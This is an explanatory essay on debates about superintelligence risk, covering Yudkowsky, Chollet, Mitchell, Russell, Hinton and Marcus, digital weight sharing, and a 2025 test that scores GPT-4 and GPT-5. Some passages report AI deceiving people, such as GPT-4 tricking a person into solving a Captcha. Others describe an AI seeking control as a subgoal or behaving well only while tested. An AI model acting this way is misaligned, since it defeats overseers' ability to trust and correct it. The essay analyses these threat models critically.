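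Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's argument, it is therefore meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because people allow it. The reply seems to refute Kelly's claim that such comparisons are meaningless. It is weaker against his claim about trade-offs, which might well rule out one machine that is best at everything. But a collection of specialised machines that together outperformed people at everything would raise much the same worry.

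Kelly also asked why human intelligence might not already be close to the maximum, and said that none of the experts he consulted could show him evidence that AI was improving exponentially. His doubt about exponential growth was fair in 2017. The idea that human intelligence is near the maximum is harder to accept, because human brains have limits unrelated to thought. Alexander suggests that brains may have stopped growing because larger heads would not fit through the birth canal. Kelly also failed to persuade Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, Felten accepted that no intelligence explosion was imminent but thought it almost certain that machines would eventually surpass people.

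François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week. He also thought that surroundings limit achievement more than brains do. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had little chance to use their intelligence. He argued that designing AI takes a whole civilisation, with its books, tools and millions of workers, so one clever machine could do no more alone than one clever person. He added that science already improves itself, yet its progress is roughly linear.

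Chollet supported the first claim with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when one averages over every conceivable problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered that the real world contains only a small, orderly part of those problems. His example was an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

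(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The rule soon adapts to any fixed bias, and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. But it never detects that a sequence is alternating between heads and tails, which a person sees at once. So the rule is more general than a fixed guess but less general than a person. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

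Yudkowsky's main evidence against the argument from civilisation was AlphaGo Zero. Many people had built up human knowledge of Go over many centuries, and one program overtook it in three days without using any of it. This refutes the idea that no single system can ever surpass the accumulated work of a civilisation. He challenged Chollet to name a feature of AI research that would make it different. One fairly obvious difference is that a Go program can simulate the whole game internally and practise at any speed, while an AI designer has to build systems, train them and see what happens. Those steps take time and money, so the result in Go is little evidence of how fast AI research could go.

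*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists four fallacies that she thought made researchers overconfident:

1. **Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.** Mitchell recalled an old joke from the critic Hubert Dreyfus and his brother, that the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards the moon.
2. **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** Walking through a crowd takes a person no effort and is very hard to program, while chess is the other way round.
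3. **Words such as "read" and "understand" describe what programs do.** Researchers may name a test "reading comprehension", but a program can score well on it without comprehending anything.
4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell held that it also depends on the body, emotions and culture.

The first three are good reasons to distrust anyone who announces that general intelligence is close. They are not evidence that it is far off, because someone who cannot judge the distance to something cannot rule out that it is near. The fourth, if true, is a stronger objection to worrying about superintelligence. Mitchell used it to argue that people cannot just assume a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue some crude goal with no human sense of what matters. Russell had taken the opposite view, remarking that a self-driving car does not start refusing certain addresses as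 it becomes a better driver. His example shows that a system can become more skilled at one narrow task without changing its goals, but Mitchell questioned whether this would hold for a mind with general understanding, and no such mind existed to test.

### Twenty years of preparation

Russell answered people who said it was too early to worry by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid. If astronomers found in 2019 that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, we would not wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because we could not know in advance how long it would take to build.

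This is the argument from lead time again, and a hypothetical example shows how much delay can matter. Suppose that preparation takes 20 years and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50. If the work starts now, it finishes in year 20, and the chance that superintelligence arrives first is 20/50, or 40%. Each year of delay adds two percentage points, so starting in ten years raises the chance to 60%. Although the expected wait for superintelligence is 25 years, a delay of six years is enough to make the work more likely than not to finish too late.

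Kelly had also used the comparison to an asteroid, but his was one that nobody had detected. He thought the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero, and that a foundation that looks for asteroids was worth supporting as long as the possibility of an impact did not govern climate policy or city planning. So he too was willing to have some people work on the problem. Whether that work deserves a small foundation or an emergency programme depends on whether superintelligence is more like Russell's asteroid or Kelly's. Russell's version overstates what anyone knew, since no one had calculated a date for superintelligence. But both versions leave out the well-funded laboratories that were trying to build it.

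A better objection is that early work may be wasted. In 1951 nobody could have learned much about controlling a language model by studying the computer at Manchester, and in 2015 nobody knew what kind of system a superintelligence would be. The calculation assumes that a year of work now is worth as much as a year of work later. If the first ten years of work are worth only half as much, they achieve five years' worth, the whole job takes 25 years, and the chance of being too late is 50%. If those ten years are worth nothing, the chance is 60%, the same as if work had started ten years later.

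The results of the early work suggest a position in between, that some of it carries over to later machines but it is hard to tell in advance which. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system by having people compare pairs of its attempts and say which was better. They tried it on simulated robots and simple video games, and OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. But Yudkowsky's institute announced at the end of 2020 that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed.

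### Whether there would be a warning

Waiting would do no harm if a reliable sign appeared early enough. If preparation takes 20 years, the sign would have to come at least 20 years before superintelligence, so people who waited for a sign that came only 10 years before would start too late.

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AI would produce many warning signs but none that everyone would accept as an alarm. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. He said a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish.

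His historical cases are about people who were very close to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Dafoe and Russell tell a similar story about Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

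These cases are selected. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and anyone who had told him it was at least fifty years away would have been right. Yudkowsky granted that such forecasts are sometimes correct, but argued that a forecaster feels much the same whether the forecast is right or wrong, because "fifty years" usually means only that the forecaster cannot yet see how to do it.

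He had some evidence that AI researchers were in this position. At a conference where famous researchers agreed that general intelligence was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The Winograd prediction seems to have held for the two years, but by the end of 2019 a language model was scoring about 90%.

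Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 researchers. One group, asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, said 44 years. Another was asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable and said 121 years. A commenter on the essay suggested that part of the gap arose because the second group had first answered questions about a series of harder and harder jobs, and wanted to place the last answer well after the others. But an estimate that shifts by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is a weak basis for deciding to wait.

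Etzioni argued in 2020 that it was still too early to worry. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary, lists some milestones he proposed as warning signs, which he called "canaries" after the birds miners used to detect bad air. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. He said there would still be ample time to design off switches after AI reached one of these milestones. He likened preparing before then to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. That comparison seems unfair, given that six of the 80 experts in his own survey expected superintelligence within 25 years.

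The canaries were also hard to interpret. Language models had already done well on the original Winograd schemas, but researchers disagreed about whether the programs understood the sentences or had picked up on quirks in the wording. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, but only in one part of the city. Yudkowsky had predicted much the same difficulty, though this doesn't show that a better-chosen sign would fail too. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone 2021) proposed choosing signs more systematically, by asking experts which abilities depend on which others and watching for the abilities that many others depend on. Even a well-chosen sign, though, is little help in estimating how many years are left.

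### A machine that has read everything

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave an example of how one missing ability could hide how much a machine would be able to do once it had it. Machines of the time could not read with real understanding, but he argued that a machine that could would soon be able to read everything people have ever written.

The arithmetic supports his argument. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. A person reading one a week would need two and a half million years to read them all, while a thousand copies of a machine that could read one a second would need about a day and a half. No human expert knows more than a small part of what is in those books, so a machine that understood them all could connect findings that no person had ever seen together. On this argument, the machine's failure at a first-grade reading test in 2016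 was not very reassuring, because a machine that could pass it properly might have gone on to do much more.

Language models provided a test of part of this sooner than most people expected. In 2019 a program from Etzioni's own institute that relied on language models scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, a kind of test he had earlier said AI routinely failed. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, which would take a person about five thousand years to read at eight hours a day. GPT-3 could translate, answer general-knowledge questions and write simple programs without separate training for each, so the best AI was no longer confined to one task as AlphaGo had been.

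GPT-3 still had surprising gaps. In OpenAI's own tests, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

None of this refutes Russell, whose claim was about a machine that reads with understanding. But he had imagined that the machine would understand first and read afterwards, whereas language models were trained on text from the start and gained whatever understanding they had from it, gradually and unevenly. This makes a sudden leap from reading less likely, because no machine is going to reach human comprehension before it has read widely. It also means that a better learner might get much more out of the same text, since GPT-3's gaps in arithmetic were plainly not due to a lack of text about it.

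Other knowledge is not in books. Kelly had argued that no intelligence, however great, could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary experiments have not been done.

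## Two different reasons for alarm about GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by May two scientists who had disagreed about neural networks for thirty years were both publicly worried about where AI was heading. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believed that GPT-4 understood language and that its successors might soon be more intelligent than people. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded two AI companies, thought it understood very little and that language models would not lead to general intelligence.

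Neither man thought AI had already caught up with people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reports that Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than us, as far as he could tell, but soon might be. But the two men worried for largely different reasons, which support different conclusions.

### Whether GPT-4 understood anything

Hinton was unsettled partly by ChatGPT's ability to explain a joke. According to a *New Yorker* profile that Chip Scanlan annotated for a journalism site, Hinton answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain the line. ChatGPT first said it implied that Fox News was fake news. After Hinton pointed out the space between "oxy" and "moron", ChatGPT identified the second pun, which compared the channel to the addictive painkiller OxyContin.

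Hinton argued that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word really accurately. Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, replied that a large enough database could make half-decent predictions by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He said he could do the same in ancient Greek, without knowing the language, if he had enough text. He also listed chatbot failures, including an answer that two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks, and a failure to infer that Mary Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother after learning that he was her son.

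A system that only looked up similar sentences couldn't explain a new joke, and Marcus granted that language models do more than that. But a model can predict well on average and still predict some kinds of sentence very badly, so Hinton's argument doesn't show that it understands everything it can talk about. Both men's examples fit a model that does some things well and others badly.

### Mortal computation

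Hinton's main reason for alarm came out of a project on saving electricity. He says in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) that he was trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. For fifty years he had assumed that making computers more like the brain would make them better. Early in 2023 he decided that digital computers had an advantage the brain could never have.

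A digital chip drives its transistors hard enough that each one is clearly on or off. This takes a lot of power, but it means chips of the same kind give the same results, so a file of weights that works on one machine works on another. If a machine is destroyed, its owner can load the file onto a new one without losing anything.

An analog computer lets voltages and currents take any value and uses their physics to compute. The current through a component equals the voltage times the component's conductance (how easily current passes through it), so one component can do a multiplication that takes a digital chip many switching operations. But no two analog components are quite alike. A network that learns on such hardware comes to rely on the quirks of that particular piece, and its weights are useless on any other. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because what the network has learned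 is lost when its hardware fails.

Brains have the same limitation. In an interview with the investment firm Radical Ventures in late 2022, Hinton said that one person's connection strengths would not work at all in someone else's head. He compared a billion mortal computers to a billion toddlers, each of whom has to learn separately from examples. Mortal computers also can't use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation works out how to adjust every connection by sending information about each error back through the network, which requires an exact model of what the hardware did.

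An old analog machine can pass on its knowledge only if a newer one learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this process "slow and painful" in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital models can also learn by imitation, and they get more out of it than people do. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, explains that the student model sees the probability the teacher model gives to each of 32,000 possible continuations, and that even tiny probabilities are informative. For example, if the teacher gives "garbage truck" a small probability as the label for a BMW, but gives "carrot" a far smaller one, the student learns that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

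Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same distinction. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AGI may require mortal computation, because intelligent behaviour is closely tied to surviving in an environment that could destroy you. If this is right, being copyable from machine to machine is a sign that a model lacks something. But the argument is incomplete without an account of which tasks a copyable machine could never do, and language models have kept learning tasks without having anything to survive. The energy argument for mortal hardware is stronger, since one megawatt would run more than 30,000 machines at 30 watts each.

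### How copies pool what they learn

The advantage that worried Hinton is that digital copies can learn together. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* has his account of how this works, which comes to four steps:

1. Developers load the same weights onto many machines and give each copy different text to read.
2. Each copy works out how it would like to change every weight to predict its own text better.
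3. The copies send one another these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every copy makes the average change, so all of them are identical again and ready for the next batch.

For a single weight *w* and *N* copies that propose the changes *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the rule is

new *w* = *w* + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *N*

If a weight is 0.50 and three copies of the model compute changes of +0.06, −0.01 and +0.01, the average change is +0.02 and the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. Each training step does this for every weight in the model, perhaps a trillion of them.

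In the Queen's lecture, Hinton imagines a university with a thousand courses. A thousand students each take a different course and keep sharing their weights, and after a few years they all know the content of every course. He thinks this is why GPT-4 could know so much more than any person.

The description of training is accurate, but the comparison with students is a little misleading. The average of the proposed changes is the change a single copy would have computed if it had processed all the text before adjusting its weights. A thousand copies are therefore like one student who reads a thousand times as fast. That is a huge practical benefit, but it is different from having a thousand specialists who each master a subject and then combine what they know.

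Averaging also works only while the copies' weights stay similar. Suppose two networks learn separately to recognise cats and dogs, and one uses its first node for cats and its second for dogs, while the other does the reverse. Averaging their weights gives two nodes that each respond a bit to both animals, so the merged network is worse than either original. Copies that have changed only slightly from a common starting point can sometimes be merged successfully, but that doesn't mean any two expert networks can be.

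The argument has a bigger gap when applied to models in use. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is true of copies in training, but the copies of GPT-4 that answered the public's questions generally had fixed weights, so what a user taught one copy did not reach the others. A company can collect conversations, train a new version on them and install it everywhere, but this takes weeks or months, and people decide what goes into the training.

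So in 2023 the sharing argument mainly explained how GPT-4 had acquired its knowledge. Its force as a warning depends on whether developers find a reliable way for models to learn on the job. If they did, a thousand copies could do a thousand different jobs and all of them could learn from every job, which no human organisation can do. Learning on the job would matter much more for a machine that can pool its experience than for a single person, and the benefit could come soon after the ability did.

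### Bits and connections

Hinton also estimated the size of the advantage. He says that a sentence carries about 100 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they share their changes. On these figures, one exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences. In another lecture, which Stellar Moments also summarises, he used a billion bits for the exchange, which is equivalent to ten million sentences.

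Neither ratio measures knowledge. A copy's proposed changes depend only on the text it has just read and the weights that all the copies already have. A 500-word page contains about 3,000 bits at Hinton's rate. The changes a copy sends after reading it might fill a trillion bits, but another copy could have computed them all from the page, so they can't carry more than 3,000 bits of new information about the world.

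The exchange saves the other copies the work of studying. Someone who downloads a textbook receives all its information in a second but still has to spend months learning it. When one copy studies a page, the others get the effect of having studied it without reading it. Hinton is right that people have nothing like this, but the number of copies is a fairer estimate of the benefit, because 10,000 copies can get through the reading at most 10,000 times as fast as one.

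Hinton also compared the number of connections in the brain and in AI. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, says the brain has about 100 trillion connections and reports Hinton's estimate that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, or at most about 1% as many. Yet Hinton thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, and suggested it might have a much better learning algorithm than we do.

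Marcus objected that connections in the brain and in neural networks are too different to compare by number. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and the type matters, but the networks in chatbots don't represent these types. He also objected to the comparison of knowledge. A chatbot had confidently and falsely told him that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta, and it is hard to measure the knowledge of a system that contains a great deal of information but also produces such falsehoods.

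Even if Hinton's figures are right, they don't establish that GPT-4 has a better learning algorithm than a person. A person probably hears and reads a few hundred million words by the age of twenty. GPT-3's training text was roughly a thousand times as long, and GPT-4 presumably trained on more. If GPT-4 knew hundreds of times as much as a person after reading at least a thousand times as much, it learned no more from each word than a person does, and perhaps less. It does store more knowledge in each connection, so which learning algorithm is better depends on whether connections or experience are scarce.

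Hamilton reports an answer to this, which is that a trained system can learn new things very quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new result faster than a high-school student. GPT-4 could often learn a task from a few examples in its context window. But unlike the physicist, it didn't retain what it had learned outside that context.

Hinton's best example of why the quantity of experience might matter is medical. He imagined a family doctor who had seen a hundred million patients, of whom perhaps 500 resembled a new patient with strange symptoms. Such a case turns up once in 200,000 patients, so a doctor who sees 20,000 people in a career would probably never meet one. A machine with that much experience would have a skill that no human doctor could have, without reasoning any better.

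### From knowing more to taking over

To be superintelligent, an AI that knows thousands of times as much as a person would also have to reason and plan better than people do. At a talk in October 2023, Hinton said that training on video would make networks more capable and that they could learn much faster by handling things in the physical world (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). He guessed that they would become far more intelligent than people and take over, though he hoped he was wrong.

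Nothing about copying or averaging makes a system seek control, so the step from intelligence to takeover needs a separate argument. He gave one at a conference that Brown covered. People will want AI systems to break large goals into smaller ones, and because more control helps with almost any goal, a capable system would probably find control a useful subgoal. It would also have read Machiavelli and every novel about deceit, so it could persuade people to pull levers that it couldn't reach itself. The sharing argument adds a reason to think that such a system might come sooner than people expected and would be hard to outwit.

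Hinton's forecasts deserve some caution. In 2016 he predicted that within five years AI would be much better than doctors at reading medical images, and he later admitted he was wrong. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (December 2024), he gave a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within roughly four to nineteen years.

He also said there that he regretted having always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. Etzioni and Ng had defended the same view in the previous decade. As one of the inventors of the relevant technology, he was well placed to notice if that view stopped being reasonable, but he didn't do so until he was 75. His case makes it harder to rely on experts to notice in time, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

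### Mediocre AI with access

Marcus did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves soon. In March 2023 he agreed with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. But Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that an AI did not need to be superintelligent to cause serious problems. He worried about "MAI risk", his term for the risk from mediocre AI that companies deploy widely even though it is unreliable.

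He wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often depends on access. An idiot with the nuclear codes, for example, could destroy the world. Software gets access when people connect it to other systems. A company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any program. In a test that OpenAI reported, GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to block bots.

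A false alarm in 1983 shows how a system's access can matter more than its intelligence. A Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The system was not intelligent in any sense, but it nearly caused a catastrophe because it was connected to a chain of people who might have launched a counterattack. If it had been able to launch missiles itself, disconnecting it would have been more urgent than making it cleverer.

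Marcus's argument covers two different dangers. One is accidents. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a hundred people trying it in a laboratory will probably never notice. But if the public has a hundred million conversations with it a day, about a thousand of them will include such advice.

The other danger is crime. Mediocre AI is most useful to criminals for work in which a failed attempt does them little harm. Marcus quotes a report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that language models would make phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) faster, more convincing and more common. A fraudster who sends a million messages can make a good living even if 999 in every 1,000 fail. Someone making a biological weapon can tolerate far fewer failures, because each one uses up time and materials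 and might kill them.

These are good reasons to worry about systems that exist or soon will, but they have almost no bearing on superintelligence. The idiot with the codes is dangerous because somebody gave him the codes, and the remedy is to take them back. A superintelligence would be worrying partly because it might get the codes without anyone's permission. Marcus is right that power comes from access, but intelligence is one way to get access, so power and intelligence are less separate than his slogan implies.

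CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* reports that he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not a later statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thought the extinction scenarios were not concrete enough. He instead described a disaster in which people use AI to manipulate markets, the victims blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war.

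### The dress rehearsal

Marcus did connect his worry to Hinton's, saying that people should treat language models as a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. He wrote that the real issue was control, and that nobody had much control over the AI of 2023. He also endorsed Hinton's remark that it was reasonable to worry now about losing control of AI, even though it would not happen in the next year or two.

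This argument doesn't require language models to lead to superintelligence. If superintelligence comes from some quite different technology, companies will still be in a hurry to release it and governments will still have to decide what to allow. People and institutions that have learned to test systems before release, report accidents and limit what software can access will be better prepared, even if the engineering doesn't carry over.

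It is less certain how much they would help. Practice is useful to the extent that it resembles the real problem, and Marcus's main complaint about language models was that they make things up and don't know what they are doing. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes. A system that understood its situation and wanted control might instead behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and practice with systems that fail openly would not teach anyone to detect this. A society that deals successfully with many chatbot scandals might also wrongly conclude that it can always fix AI after something goes wrong.

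The rehearsal could still show whether people can hold back when they have reason to. In 2023 they mostly couldn't: more than 27,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and the companies carried on. Hinton thought this was inevitable while companies and countries were competing. Their failure to hold back over a mediocre system is some evidence of what they would do with a better one.

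### Dangerous without being general

Transformer's later article *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes the broader argument more directly. A hostile expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology, and large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. The article compares this kind of danger to a toddler with a gun. It predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else.

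The argument works because a person can supply the skills an AI lacks. Suppose an attack takes five skills. An attacker who has four of them can use an AI that is good at the fifth, even if it fails at the rest. An attacker with just one needs a much more general AI that has the other four. How general an AI must be to cause a catastrophe therefore depends on who is using it. As models improve at one skill after another, they could help more people, and far more people have two of the five skills than have four.

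This answers the common objection that a system which fails at simple tasks cannot be dangerous. Such failures are reassuring only if the attacker can't do those tasks either. Miscounting the objects in a picture doesn't make a model any safer in the hands of a virologist, who can count them without help. But the argument shows only that narrow capability could be enough to make a model dangerous. Whether a particular model gives an attacker the missing skill is a factual question about break-ins and laboratory work, and the most useful evidence came later.

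The article accepts that some dangers, including loss of control, depend on AGI. This seems right for a permanent loss of control over the world, since the system would have to cope with whatever people tried in order to stop it. But smaller losses of control don't require AGI. In 1988 a simple self-copying program escaped its author's control within hours, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. It could do only one thing, and administrators stopped it within days because it couldn't adapt.

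### Different dangers, different remedies

Someone who accepts the argument from narrow capability could still object that it gives no reason to work on superintelligence, because the two dangers call for different measures. In the Nobel interview, Hinton also separated the misuse of AI, where people are still in charge, from the longer-term danger that AI takes over. The table lists some measures he suggested in that interview and in the one Digital Watch transcribed, along with his view in the Queen's lecture of whether rival governments could cooperate.

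| Danger | Measure Hinton suggested | Could rival governments cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Companies should not release the weights of large models | No, because they attack one another |
| Fake videos before elections | Show the public fakes and then expose them; add codes that link to the genuine source | No, because they interfere in one another's elections |
| AI taking over | Basic research on whether people can stay in control | Yes, because none of them wants to lose power to a machine |

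He may be too optimistic about the last row. Each government would want everyone's AI to be controllable, but each might think its own was controllable enough and that slowing down would let a rival get ahead. He suggested that countries share research on making AI benevolent while keeping their most capable models secret. That would help only if the research worked on models the researchers had never seen.

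The measures can even conflict. A model that did exactly what its user wanted would solve much of the problem of control, but it would also help a terrorist. To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse some requests, so a model sometimes acts against its user's wishes. Developers who worry about both dangers have to decide whom the model should obey and when.

Some measures help with both. Keeping a model's weights secure prevents criminals from getting a copy they could retrain, and lets the developer withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Restricting what a model can access limits the damage from a fraudster, an accident or a system pursuing its own goals.

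The two dangers differ more sharply in whether a society can correct its early mistakes. After a wave of AI-assisted fraud, banks can change their procedures and police can study what happened, so a society can usually respond poorly at first and then improve. Hinton told CBS that people normally get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally novel, and that they can't let that happen with AI. If a superintelligence took control, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake.

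## What the models of 2025 lacked, and the gap in long-term memory

Hinton and Marcus had argued about GPT-4 largely by trading examples, which left it unclear how much the model lacked overall. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Marcus and 31 colleagues tried to measure this. Their tests compare a model with a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its abilities, and give it a score from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

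### A test borrowed from psychology

The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at imagining how a flat pattern will fold up, so the theory treats both skills as signs of one broader ability, visual processing.

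The theory has three levels, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, the broad abilities above them, and a single general factor at the top. The general factor reflects a pattern in test results: people who do well on one kind of test usually do better than average on the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and deliberately left out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the same ten and also gives a standard list of 16 from psychology, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement.

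The framework describes tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can put the tasks to a model and judge the answers by hand. The framework recommends rewording the published questions in case a company has trained its model on them. This makes cheating harder, but two graders could well arrive at different totals.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ten abilities

The table gives each model's marks out of 10, with a sample of what the tests ask for.

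| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each guess | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
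| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
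| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. (An earlier version of the paper gave 58%, and some later work uses that figure.)

Each mark is the sum of smaller ones. The mark for on-the-spot reasoning combines deduction (2 points), induction (finding the rule behind a pattern, 4 points), understanding what other people know and believe (2 points), planning (1 point) and adaptation (1 point), which is the hidden-rule task in the table. GPT-5 got half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

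For retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer includes the correction that he never fought there.

The low marks for speed look odd because Bostrom expected speed to be one of machines' main advantages. Both models got full marks for speed in reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for reacting to a signal, comparing images or moving a mouse pointer. The test also gives no credit for exceeding the adult standard, so a model that writes a hundred times faster than a person gets the same single point as a competent typist. A model that could settle famous conjectures would get the same 10 points for mathematics as an adult who had mastered calculus.

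A score of 57% therefore measures how much of the range of human abilities a model covers, not how dangerous its best abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some dangerous kinds of AI, such as one that can create a pandemic pathogen, could arrive before AGI.

The paper acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. Planning counts for no more than moving a mouse pointer, which is hard to defend. Older versions of the psychological theory treat storing and retrieving memories as one ability. Combining the two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score to 61%. If memory storage instead counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would get 44%. GPT-4 would get 28% and 21% under the same two schemes. GPT-5 scores about twice as much either way, so its progress over GPT-4 is better established than how far it still has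 to go.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Sorting nonsense words is a fair sign of a person's working memory because people who do it well also tend to do well on related tasks. Psychologists established this by testing people, and those connections can fail in a machine. GPT-5, for example, can do calculus but can't remember the previous day. When a model passes one of these tests, we learn that it can do that task, but much less about what else it can do.

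### A score that punishes weakness

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and its "amnesia" would still severely limit what it could do. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that counts such gaps more heavily. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten marks as percentages, it uses the generalised mean

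AGI(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low marks pull the result down harder. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root. A system with just two abilities, scoring 90 and 10, would get 50 at *p* = 1, 30 at *p* = 0, and 18 at *p* = −1. Fourati's final score is the average of all the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1:

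| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Several of the ten marks look too high under the same method. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% if strong parts of that ability can't make up for weak ones either.
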